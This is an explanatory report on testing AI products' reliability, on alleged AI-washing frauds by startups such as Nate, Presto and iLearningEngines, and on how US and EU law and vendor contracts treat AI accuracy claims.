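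| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly level on average, but Opus 5 completed almost twice as many tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.4 and was still far more consistent. A company that could find out which tasks Astra handles, and give it only those, might well prefer it. (The third column uses the number of tasks with 20 successes. Li and colleagues report 30.6% for GPT-5.4, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which Milletarì and Kundu show tends to overestimate.)

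Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at a single task show only that the failure rate on that task is below about 14%. Failures could also be hard to spot. In an analysis of 12 of the models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed something in the records, so a user might have thought the job was done.

Other recent tests show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 all five times. The best result in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) was higher, with Claude Opus 5 having a 78.8% chance of succeeding in all three attempts, though on only 17 tasks.

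Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see how reliability has changed over time. They measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness to changes in the task, and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates.

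They found that this score had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. Progress was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on a set of 165 research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of tackling a problem. The overall score depends on how the researchers weighted its parts, and the study doesn't cover the newest models. But the more recent results from Li and colleagues also suggest that buyers shouldn't infer consistency from average accuracy.

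### Choosing a confidence threshold

The insurer's tool falls short of 99%, but it may still be able to handle the easy letters without a clerk. Suppose the tool gives each letter a confidence score, and the insurer wants errors in at most 1% of the letters that no clerk handles. The insurer draws another 500 letters from its files, separate from the test set, and tries several score thresholds on them.

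| Threshold | Letters at or above it | Of these, letters with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 450 | 27 | 6.0% |
| 90% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 350 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 200 | 0 | 0% |

A threshold of 95% seems to meet the target and would spare the clerks 70% of the letters. But the insurer picked it because it did well on these letters, and some of that may be luck. So the insurer has to check the threshold on letters it didn't use to choose it, such as the 500 in its main test. Suppose 348 of those score at least 95%, and 5 of the 348 contain an error. The error rate is then 1.4%, with an exact interval of about 0.5% to 3.3%, so the insurer can't be confident that it has met its target.

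It could accept a higher error rate, or raise the threshold to 99% and send more letters to the clerks. If it raises the threshold, it needs to check again with new letters. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 letters above the new threshold with no errors. Only about 40% of letters score that high, so it would have to draw about 750.

This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but on the research tasks their confidence scores were not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The insurer therefore can't rely on good calibration alone to decide which letters a clerk should read.

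## How have buyers and investors been misled, and what would have exposed the claims?

The insurer's test assumes that software reads the letters. If the vendor secretly sent them to clerks in another country, the tool might well pass, because people can read letters accurately. US authorities have accused some AI companies of using hidden workers in this way, and others of inventing customers or revenue. Some cases rest on indictments and complaints, which contain only allegations. Others ended in settlements, where the company accepted an order without admitting or denying the regulator's findings.

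### Nate's one-tap checkout

Nate, a New York startup, offered an app that was meant to let users buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him, and prosecutors charged him with fraud.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand.

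The same employee had also tried the app in a test purchase that Saniger arranged. The purchase went through, but that proved little, since it would have done so whether software or a person filled in the form. The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

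Timing the orders would have been a better test. Saniger told a second fund that the average order took 10 seconds, much less time than a person would need to type an address and card details. During the first funding round, only people Nate had let in could use the app, so investors couldn't easily test it anonymously. But Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020, almost a year before the second round closed. An investor could then have placed 20 orders from friends' accounts and checked when the shops confirmed them.

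Investors could also have asked to see the automation figures. Nate had a dashboard that displayed them, but the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a "trade secret". Secrecy is harder to justify for a success rate he was already quoting to investors than for source code, which a founder may have good reasons to withhold.

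The two funds invested $4 million each in 2020. The first added $5.4 million in the second round, which raised about $34 million. A news report quoted on Slashdot names Coatue, Forerunner Ventures and Renegade Partners among Nate's backers. The Information reported in 2022 that people were doing the AI's work (Fortune, 2025). After that report, Nate couldn't raise more money, and it closed in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing.

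Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first over AI disclosures to proceed towards trial instead of settling. The court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took orders at drive-throughs. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer. In a settled order, the SEC (2025) found these statements misleading.

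The system at Presto's largest customer ran on another company's technology, and Presto hadn't verified that supplier's rates. In Presto's own system, software transcribed the driver's speech, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order from the transcripts. Presto began piloting a better version in June 2023, but people still had to enter about 70% of its orders.

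Presto could report such high rates because it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker in Manila typed in the whole order and restaurant staff didn't touch it, the order counted as automated. Even by that definition, the average Presto later disclosed for restaurants using its own technology was only 85%. The share of orders completed without any human help was zero for the original version and about 30% for the pilot.

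The restaurants may still have received accurate orders, since one Presto executive wrote that accuracy could reach 95% or more with human help. But the need for human help matters a lot to an investor, because a company that relies on people has to hire more of them as it adds restaurants, while software alone can serve a thousand more at little extra cost.

Investors put about $55.5 million into the deal that took Presto public in September 2022, and $9.5 million more in May 2023. By then, several executives had raised concerns. In January 2023, one complained that Presto was quoting accuracy above 95% to investors even though the "AI is doing NONE of the work". A stock analyst who covered the company took the rates to mean no human had intervened, and learned otherwise from a filing in November 2023.

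Investors could have asked Presto what share of orders went through without any human involvement, on site or remote, and requested the logs. Ordinary research also revealed weaknesses in the business. In December 2022, an asset manager who had read Presto's materials and met its executives told the company it should be more open about having only one commercial deployment, very little revenue from it and no patented technology. The manager warned that people who had to find this out for themselves would be unlikely to invest. The SEC's order does not indicate that the manager also discovered the workers abroad.

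Presto paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, and the SEC took the company's poor finances into account. Nasdaq delisted Presto's shares in 2024. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that a group led by Remus Capital bought the company's assets that December and provided $18 million in new capital. The business kept its team, customers and voice product.

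### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a British startup, sold custom-made apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company collapsed in 2025, a story spread that Indian programmers had really done the work credited to Natasha. International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* repeats the claim that nearly 700 engineers were coding customers' requests by hand.

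Former engineers dispute this in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, published by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that had published the story a week earlier. They said about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the language models GPT and Claude. Separately, Builder.ai used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build customers' apps. It hadn't hidden them, since its 2021 marketing promised that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would do the work. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

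Builder.ai's engineers have their own reputations to protect, but even without their account, the popular story that hundreds of hidden programmers did the chatbot's work is implausible. A person might need 10 to 30 minutes to write the code that a user expects from a chatbot almost at once, and by 2024 a language model could do this faster and more cheaply. The engineers' account doesn't settle whether Builder.ai exaggerated in its early years. The Wall Street Journal questioned its AI claims in 2019, and a former executive sued it that year, alleging that it had overstated its technology.

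The evidence of misleading revenue figures is stronger. According to the Financial Times report that the newsletter quotes, Builder.ai cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and planned to cut its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Both original figures were about four times the revised ones. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with accounts the company had sent to its auditor, which is weaker evidence than a court finding.

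Builder.ai raised more than $445 million from investors, including Microsoft. In May 2025, the lender Viola Credit seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company went bankrupt. An investor who tested Natasha, the company's AI assistant, to check whether the AI was fake would have found a real product. Finding the missing revenue would have required matching invoices to bank deposits and asking customers what they had paid.

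### iLearningEngines' customers

In April 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Harish Chidambaran and Farhan Naqvi, the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for staff training. Carrier Management (2026) reports that both men were arrested. The company had reported revenue of $421 million for 2023, more than 1,000 business customers and 4.4 million users.

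According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors allege that sham customers and contracts accounted for at least 90% of that revenue. Employees, friends and relatives controlled many of the supposed customers. The company allegedly sent them money from investors and lenders, which they sent back as if paying for software.

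Two lenders had provided iLearningEngines with $40 million and $20 million, and the company's market value peaked at $1.5 billion, according to Information Age. Its share price fell by more than half in August 2024 after Hindenburg Research published *iLearningEngines*. Hindenburg had bet on the price falling, so it had a motive to make the company look bad. But much of its evidence came from records that other investors could have consulted.

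iLearningEngines claimed revenue of $138 million from India in 2022, but its only Indian subsidiary reported about $850,000 for the year to March 2023. That alone doesn't prove fraud, because a company can book Indian sales elsewhere. However, the company's filings also showed that an unnamed "Technology Partner" had collected $389.4 million of its 2023 revenue and charged it $388.2 million for services. This left only $1.2 million from nearly all of its reported business.

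Hindenburg identified the partner as a company in Dubai. An archived copy of a related company's website listed Chidambaran as its American contact, and Indian records listed iLearningEngines employees as directors of an affiliate. Before iLearningEngines went public, the SEC had asked it whether the partner was a related party, and it had said no.

After Hindenburg's report, the defendants allegedly sent a lender a false contract confirmation to reassure it. A lender can guard against this by finding the customer's contact details itself and speaking to someone there who uses the software. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy in December 2024 and later went into liquidation, with more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities. The charges are still allegations, and Debevoise points out that they describe conventional accounting fraud that has little to do with whether the AI worked.

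### When there was little or no AI to test

Some investment firms advertised AI they didn't have. Delphia said its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found both claims false in 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. A client could have asked which model produced a given recommendation, what data it used, and whether it made the recommendation before or after the price moved.

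Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fraudulent views of online adverts. When it went public, it said KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleges that the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case over accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day. An investor could have asked the customer that had supposedly trialled KAI for the original results.

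Newer cases follow the same pattern. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against Nathan Fuller alleges that he raised about $12.3 million from about 150 investors, partly by promising to use AI trading bots. Anyone considering such a scheme can check it by getting account statements directly from the exchange or bank that holds the money.

### Scanners and a chatbot for schools

Schools have bought products based on selective evidence. Hundreds of American schools use Evolv's AI weapons scanners. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had misled schools about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student.

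Evolv settled without a fine and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. It said the case concerned past marketing and did not challenge the system's value for security. That may be fair for guns, which the scanners seem to detect better than knives.

A university centre had already tested the scanners. The BBC reported in 2022 that the system had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), a result that appeared in the centre's full report but not in the public version. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a miss rate below about 22%. A school could have asked the centre for the full report, or had a member of staff walk through the scanner with a kitchen knife.

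AllHere made a chatbot called Ed for the Los Angeles school district under a contract worth up to $6 million. The district launched Ed in March 2024, and within about three months AllHere had run out of money and sent most of its staff home. The Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin.

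Prosecutors allege that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and that she exaggerated its customer list. The supposed customers included the New York City and Atlanta school systems. Both are public bodies, so an investor or the Los Angeles district could have phoned them or requested the contracts under public records laws. The alleged fraud targeted investors, but the district also depended on the company's survival.

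### Demonstrations and Devin

A demonstration can mislead even when nothing in it is fake, because the vendor chooses the task, the number of attempts and the recording it shows. Some demonstrations are also staged. The SEC alleged that the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype rolling downhill so that it appeared to be driving. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the US advertising industry's own watchdog has repeatedly objected to demonstrations that imply performance AI products can't consistently deliver.

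Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition, is a milder case. Cognition launched it in March 2024, calling it the first AI software engineer and releasing videos of it completing programming jobs. One video showed Devin working on a task from the freelance site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown examined the video and argued that Devin hadn't delivered what the client had asked for and had spent part of its time fixing errors in code it had written.

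The research lab Answer.AI later gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work and published the results in January 2025. Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14, and gave inconclusive results on 3. The testers couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, since it failed at some that resembled its successes. It also sometimes spent days on approaches that could not work.

With 3 successes in 20, the 95% interval for the success rate is 3% to 38%. Cognition had said at launch that Devin solved 13.86% of the tasks it tried on SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The tasks were different and Devin had since changed, but the published score was a much better guide to Answer.AI's results than the videos were. A buyer who read only that score would have expected Devin to fail most of the time.

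These results are now out of date because coding agents have improved so much. By mid-2026, the best score on the harder SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, although faulty tasks make that figure hard to interpret. Agents' performance still varies from one attempt to the next, so a single impressive recording remains weak evidence.

### What an investor can check

An investor should test the live product with inputs and accounts that the company can't recognise. They should time each request as well as check the answer, because hidden workers can answer correctly but usually take longer than software. Sending a sudden burst of requests also helps. If the first five take ten seconds and the next hundred take an hour, people may be doing the work. Overloaded software can also slow down, so the investor should ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion.

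Logs can show how often people intervene, but the company may define "intervene" as Presto did. The investor should ask for a random sample of complete records showing every person and program that worked on each order, then compare the claimed automation rate with the payroll and contractors' bills. If a company handles 100,000 orders a month and a person needs five minutes for each, processing them all by hand would take about 52 full-time employees working 160 hours a month.

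| Orders completed without a person | Orders handled by people | Full-time workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | about 3 |
| 30% | 70,000 | about 36 |
| 0% | 100,000 | about 52 |

A company that claims 95% automation but pays 50 people to process orders should explain what those people do. They might be labelling training data or answering customers' questions, and an investor can check by watching them work for a day.

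Calls to customers are useful only if the company doesn't choose whom to call. The investor should take the full customer list from the company's accounts and pick customers at random, weighted by reported revenue. If 90% of that revenue comes from fake customers, the chance that three picks are all genuine is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The investor should find the phone numbers independently and ask each customer how much it paid, since a company can also inflate the revenue from real customers.

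Bank statements help, but they might not expose the kind of scheme prosecutors describe at iLearningEngines, because money did arrive from the supposed customers. An investor would also need to check whether the company had been sending money to the same firms.

Finally, the investor should ask for records of errors, complaints, refunds and cancellations, and read a random sample. If a shopping app claims that 97% of orders succeed but refunds 8% of them for wrong sizes or addresses, the two figures conflict. A low refund rate is less informative, since many customers never notice a mistake or don't bother to complain.

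### Why sophisticated investors skip these checks

In a survey of 885 venture capitalists that Paul Gompers and colleagues published in 2020, the average firm spent 118 hours on due diligence for each deal and called 10 references. But 47% of respondents named the management team as the most important factor in choosing investments. An investor who mainly assesses the founders may also rely on them to describe the technology.

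People also rely on each other's judgement. Three former Builder.ai engineers said they hadn't seen any warning signs, and the newsletter cites Microsoft's investment as a reason for their confidence. One said he trusted the leadership because the chief executive had won an entrepreneurship award from the accounting firm Ernst and Young. If insiders were reassured by a famous investor, outsiders probably were too. But a later investor can't know what an earlier one checked without asking, and the earlier one may have relied on someone else.

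A further investment from an existing backer can be equally misleading. The fund that made Nate's test purchase invested again in 2021, and Saniger allegedly never corrected what he had told it the first time. Others could have taken the new investment as a sign that the fund had seen the technology working, though the SEC's complaint doesn't show that anyone did.

Deadlines may also play a part. iLearningEngines went public by merging with Arrowroot, a shell company that had raised $287.5 million to buy a software business. After failing to find a suitable target, Arrowroot extended its deadline by four months, and it announced the merger about a month later. Such a shell normally has to return the money if it can't complete a deal, so its sponsors have a reason to accept a doubtful one.

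Arrowroot's other shareholders could take their money back instead of owning part of iLearningEngines, and nearly all did. By the time the merger closed, the fund had shrunk by 98%, to $5.9 million. Withdrawals on this scale were common in such deals at the time, so they don't show that these investors had spotted a fraud.

The fund was investing millions, so it could easily have afforded to test Nate's app. Twenty anonymous purchases would have cost a few hundred dollars and taken an afternoon.

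### Don't early investors knowingly buy an aspiration?

Most startups don't have a finished product, and investors know it. A fund can lose only what it invests in a startup, but one great success can return a hundred times that amount. So it may be rational for investors to move fast, accept that some founders exaggerate, and worry more about missing a company like Google than about funding one like Nate. Startups also often do a job by hand to find out whether anyone wants the service before they automate it, which isn't dishonest if investors know.

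But an investor who is willing to bet on unfinished technology still needs to know how unfinished it is. Suppose $4 million buys a stake that will be worth $40 million if the startup succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the AI already works, the chance of success might be 20%, which makes the stake worth $8 million on average. If nobody has built the AI yet, the chance might be 5%, which makes the stake worth $2 million on average, half its price.

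The argument also doesn't fit what investors were allegedly told. The fund asked Saniger about Nate's failure rate "today", and he answered with percentages. Presto wrote in the present tense that its product eliminated human order taking. A founder who says "we are working on it" lets investors price the risk, and some will invest anyway.

Customers have even less reason than investors to accept an aspiration as a finished product. Investors may become rich if a startup succeeds, but a school that bought its scanner gets only a working scanner.

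## What do the law and the contract require of a vendor's claim?

American advertising law is strict about launch claims, but a business that wants its money back when a product falls short usually has to rely on its contract. Vendors' standard contracts often exclude promises made in the vendor's advertising.

### The evidence has to come first

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies it to AI products as to any others. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement on advertising that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. Lawyers call the supporting evidence "substantiation." The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew it was a guess.

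A vendor that advertises "98% accurate" without evidence has broken the law even if a later test gives 98%. The FTC can still consider that test when deciding whether to bring a case, how narrow an order to write, and whether gaps in the original evidence mattered.

The amount of evidence a vendor needs depends on the claim. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If an ad doesn't say what evidence supports it, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would think reasonable. A hospital's sepsis alarm should need much stronger evidence than a tool that suggests email subject lines. A figure as exact as 98.3% also suggests that someone measured it, so a vendor would probably need a test that produced that figure on the kind of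 cases its customers have.

### Why "can't hallucinate" is probably not puffery

A vendor doesn't need evidence for puffery. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* describes two kinds: statements too subjective to prove or disprove, and exaggerations that hardly anyone would believe. Scaled Cognition's slogan "Super-Reliable Intelligence" is probably the first kind. "98% accurate" is neither, because a test can refute it and a reasonable buyer might well believe it.

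"Can't hallucinate" is a harder case. A single false output could refute it, so it isn't subjective. A vendor could still call it puffery by arguing that no sensible buyer believes any software is always right, and the National Law Review lists "perfect" as a typical word of puffery. But the argument is weak for AI products because some systems can't make certain errors, as Lean's checking of proofs shows, so a buyer has no obvious reason to dismiss the claim as a joke. Vendors also make the claim because they expect it to win customers.

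The FTC (1983) rejected a similar defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". Few people would have taken "miracle" literally, but the FTC concluded that the phrase, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, would make customers more likely to think the antenna was better than others.

Under the same policy, if reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. LexisNexis meant only that its linked citations led to real documents, and TypeSafe meant only that Jev couldn't produce an answer outside a list. Whether those definitions would protect them depends on how their customers understood the claims. The FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of the group it targets, and a programmer who has just read how Jev works may understand "can't hallucinate" more narrowly than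 a hospital manager would.

A disclaimer may not help much either. The FTC warns in its policy that accurate text or fine print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

### What Workado and Pieces agreed to

Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, settled with the FTC in 2025. Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, Workado may make a claim about how well its AI detectors work only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years.

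The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order, adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, so an old test may not be enough. The order covers detectors of text, images and video, and lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. That would have been the most useful term for buyers, but the FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention it.

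Workado paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The firm says the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI is still developing, though it expects the FTC to want information about both training and testing. A vendor therefore can't look up how many test cases it needs.

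Texas took a different approach in its settlement with Pieces, which had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes the agreement, which lasts five years. If Pieces uses a measure in its marketing, it must either clearly disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or retain an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about its products' known or foreseeable harmful uses, the kind of data and models they use, and their limitations.

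A hospital could use that disclosure to find out whether "one in 100,000" refers to summaries or to single facts, and whether anyone looks for errors in the summaries that the company's second AI passes. If Pieces chooses the auditor instead, the hospital may never see the definition and has to trust that the auditor tested something relevant. Disclosure lets customers judge the method for themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that the method is good.

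### Is the FTC retreating?

Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, argued in August 2026 that pressure on misleading AI claims had grown since the FTC began its campaign against them in 2024. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower approach, in which the FTC has largely stopped bringing cases over AI products' capabilities but still pursues companies that lie about those capabilities.

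Skadden's main evidence is the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce thousands of realistic customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, and the company agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under a new chairman, the FTC set aside the resulting order. It concluded that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

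That reversal does little to help a vendor that gives a false accuracy figure, because the case was about what Rytr's users might do with its product. In the order setting the case aside, the FTC also promised to keep acting against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". So the two law firms are mostly describing different kinds of case.

The later cases support Fleischaker on claims made to businesses. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses. Fleischaker's figure of more than a dozen in 2025 alone is hard to reconcile with that count. The thirteenth case was against CMG Media and two marketing firms, which allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool listened to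 conversations through smart devices and used what it heard to target adverts. The FTC says the tool did not exist and the companies were reselling email lists. They agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

DLA Piper adds that several recent cases are about companies lacking evidence for their claims rather than making false statements. The FTC's earlier case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", was partly of this type, because the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

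Still, 13 cases in more than two years is few compared with the number of AI launches, and none is against a leading developer of AI models. Customers also often recover little. The FTC says Air AI misled small businesses about how much they could earn. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the news site CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

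Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC opened an inquiry in autumn 2026 into two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and into the evaluator METR. The inquiry reportedly concerns how the companies control their AI agents and handle data, not their advertised accuracy.

### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It concerns companies that distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons without telling users, and has little to do with error rates (FTC, 2026). According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the argument is that AI companies lead customers to expect the best answer the technology can give, so secretly steering a model away from that answer can be deceptive.

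Frankfurt Kurnit and Inside Privacy (2026) report that the proposal treats ordinary hallucinations differently, because they result from technical limits. A vendor that expressly promises its product never hallucinates would still need evidence for that claim under the 1984 policy. The proposal would require a company that pursues a goal other than accuracy to tell users so prominently, and a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

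The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still appears to be a proposal. The comment period ended on 31 July, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. A final version would explain how the FTC reads existing law but wouldn't create new duties. In comments on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) agreed with its starting point that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

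### Investors, competitors and the advertising industry

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with what companies tell investors, as in its cases against Nate and Presto. It generally has to show that a statement was false or misleading and would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers is closer to the FTC's approach, because an adviser may not advertise a material fact without a reasonable basis for believing it can prove the fact if the SEC asks. Fleischaker reports that the SEC's technology unit has made AI misrepresentation a priority, and that shareholders have also filed several lawsuits in 2026. She advises companies to separate plans from present abilities, because a company that says "our platform can do this" needs evidence that it can do so now.

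A customer can't sue under the FTC Act. State consumer laws sometimes let customers sue, but they may exclude larger companies. In Texas, for example, a business with assets of $25 million or more can't sue under the state's main consumer statute.

Competitors have a better way to challenge a vendor's claim. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that they can sue under a federal law, the Lanham Act, and ask a court to stop a campaign before trial. If the claim is literally false, they don't need a survey to show that it deceived anyone. A competitor may also have the expertise to test the product properly, though it is unlikely to be neutral.

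The American advertising industry also has its own reviewer, the National Advertising Division (NAD). It can ask an advertiser for evidence and recommend changes, but it can't force anyone to comply. In 2025, it recommended that Apple change or drop the words "available now" for AI features, some of which hadn't been released. Fleischaker notes that the NAD has also objected to productivity claims that rest on users' impressions instead of measurements. A vendor could face that objection if it says its assistant "saves four hours a week" based on users' estimates in a survey. NAD decisions are public, so a buyer can check whether a vendor has been through a review.

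### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires some vendors to declare a product's accuracy, even if they make no advertising claims about it. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used to select job applicants, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

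The Act requires accuracy "appropriate" to the system's purpose but doesn't set a minimum percentage, so a provider could declare 85% and comply if that were suitable for the job. The declaration also doesn't guarantee that the system will be as accurate on a particular customer's cases.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many business tools will never be covered. The home insurer's letter-reading tool probably isn't high-risk, because the list includes life and health insurance but not home insurance.

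Older EU rules on misleading advertising already apply. They let courts or authorities require an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, including one made to businesses.

### How a contract can take the claim back

The insurer may rely on a website that advertises "99% accurate" and then sign a standard contract that provides the software "as is", with no promise about accuracy. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat its output as a "sole source of truth", and capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. That warning is sensible for a chatbot, but a buyer who signs similar terms for a product sold on its accuracy may have no claim if it turns out to be inaccurate.

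In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods in nearly every state. Under the code, a seller's factual statement that forms part of the bargain is a warranty, even if the seller never uses that word. A general disclaimer that contradicts the warranty can't cancel it. However, courts differ on whether the code covers software that customers use online.

The vendor may also keep the statement out of the contract with an "entire agreement" clause, under which the written contract replaces everything the parties said before. Some contracts even have the buyer declare that it didn't rely on any sales statement. In states such as New York and Delaware, a clear declaration can prevent a business from suing over those statements, even for fraud. The insurer shouldn't sign such a declaration if it chose the tool because of the 99% claim.

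English courts can refuse to enforce such a clause if it is unreasonable, and they don't let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. The broadcaster BSkyB hired the technology company EDS to build a customer service system after EDS falsely said it had properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract had an entire agreement clause and a £30 million limit on liability, but in 2010 the court held that neither protected EDS. Its owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million. A vendor that falsely claims to have tested its AI is making a similar statement, but to prove fraud a buyer needs evidence of dishonesty, which most buyers will never find.

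Some software contracts also forbid customers to publish test results. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Vendors argue that a badly run test can damage a good product's reputation. Amazon's cloud business handles that risk more fairly. Its terms have long let customers publish tests if they include everything others need to repeat them. American law protects individuals' reviews from bans in standard contracts, but a company that negotiates its own contract can't count on that protection. The insurer should at least keep the right to show its results to regulators, courts, its own advisers and other firms that share the cost of testing.

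Most online software contracts let the vendor change the product at any time. In some, the vendor promises not to "materially reduce functionality", but a tool that still extracts all ten terms, only less accurately, arguably has the same functions. The insurer's test of version 3.2 offers little protection if the vendor can replace that version the next day.

### A warranty that a test can enforce

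The insurer can avoid most of these problems by writing the claim into the contract, along with the test that will determine whether it is true.

| Part | What the contract could provide |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2, on the settings listed in an appendix |
| Test set | 500 letters drawn at random from the past six months, which the vendor hasn't seen |
| Measure | Correct terms divided by all terms stated in the letters, with blanks counted as errors |
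| Threshold | At least 98.5% of terms correct, and no more than three letters with the wrong sum insured |
| Grading | Two clerks write the answer key without seeing the output, and a named outside expert settles disputes |
| Remedy | A quarter of the monthly fee back until the tool passes, and a right to leave with a refund of prepaid fees if it hasn't passed within 60 days |
| Updates | 30 days' notice, with the old version available until the new one passes the test |
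| Regular tests | A new test every six months, even without an update |

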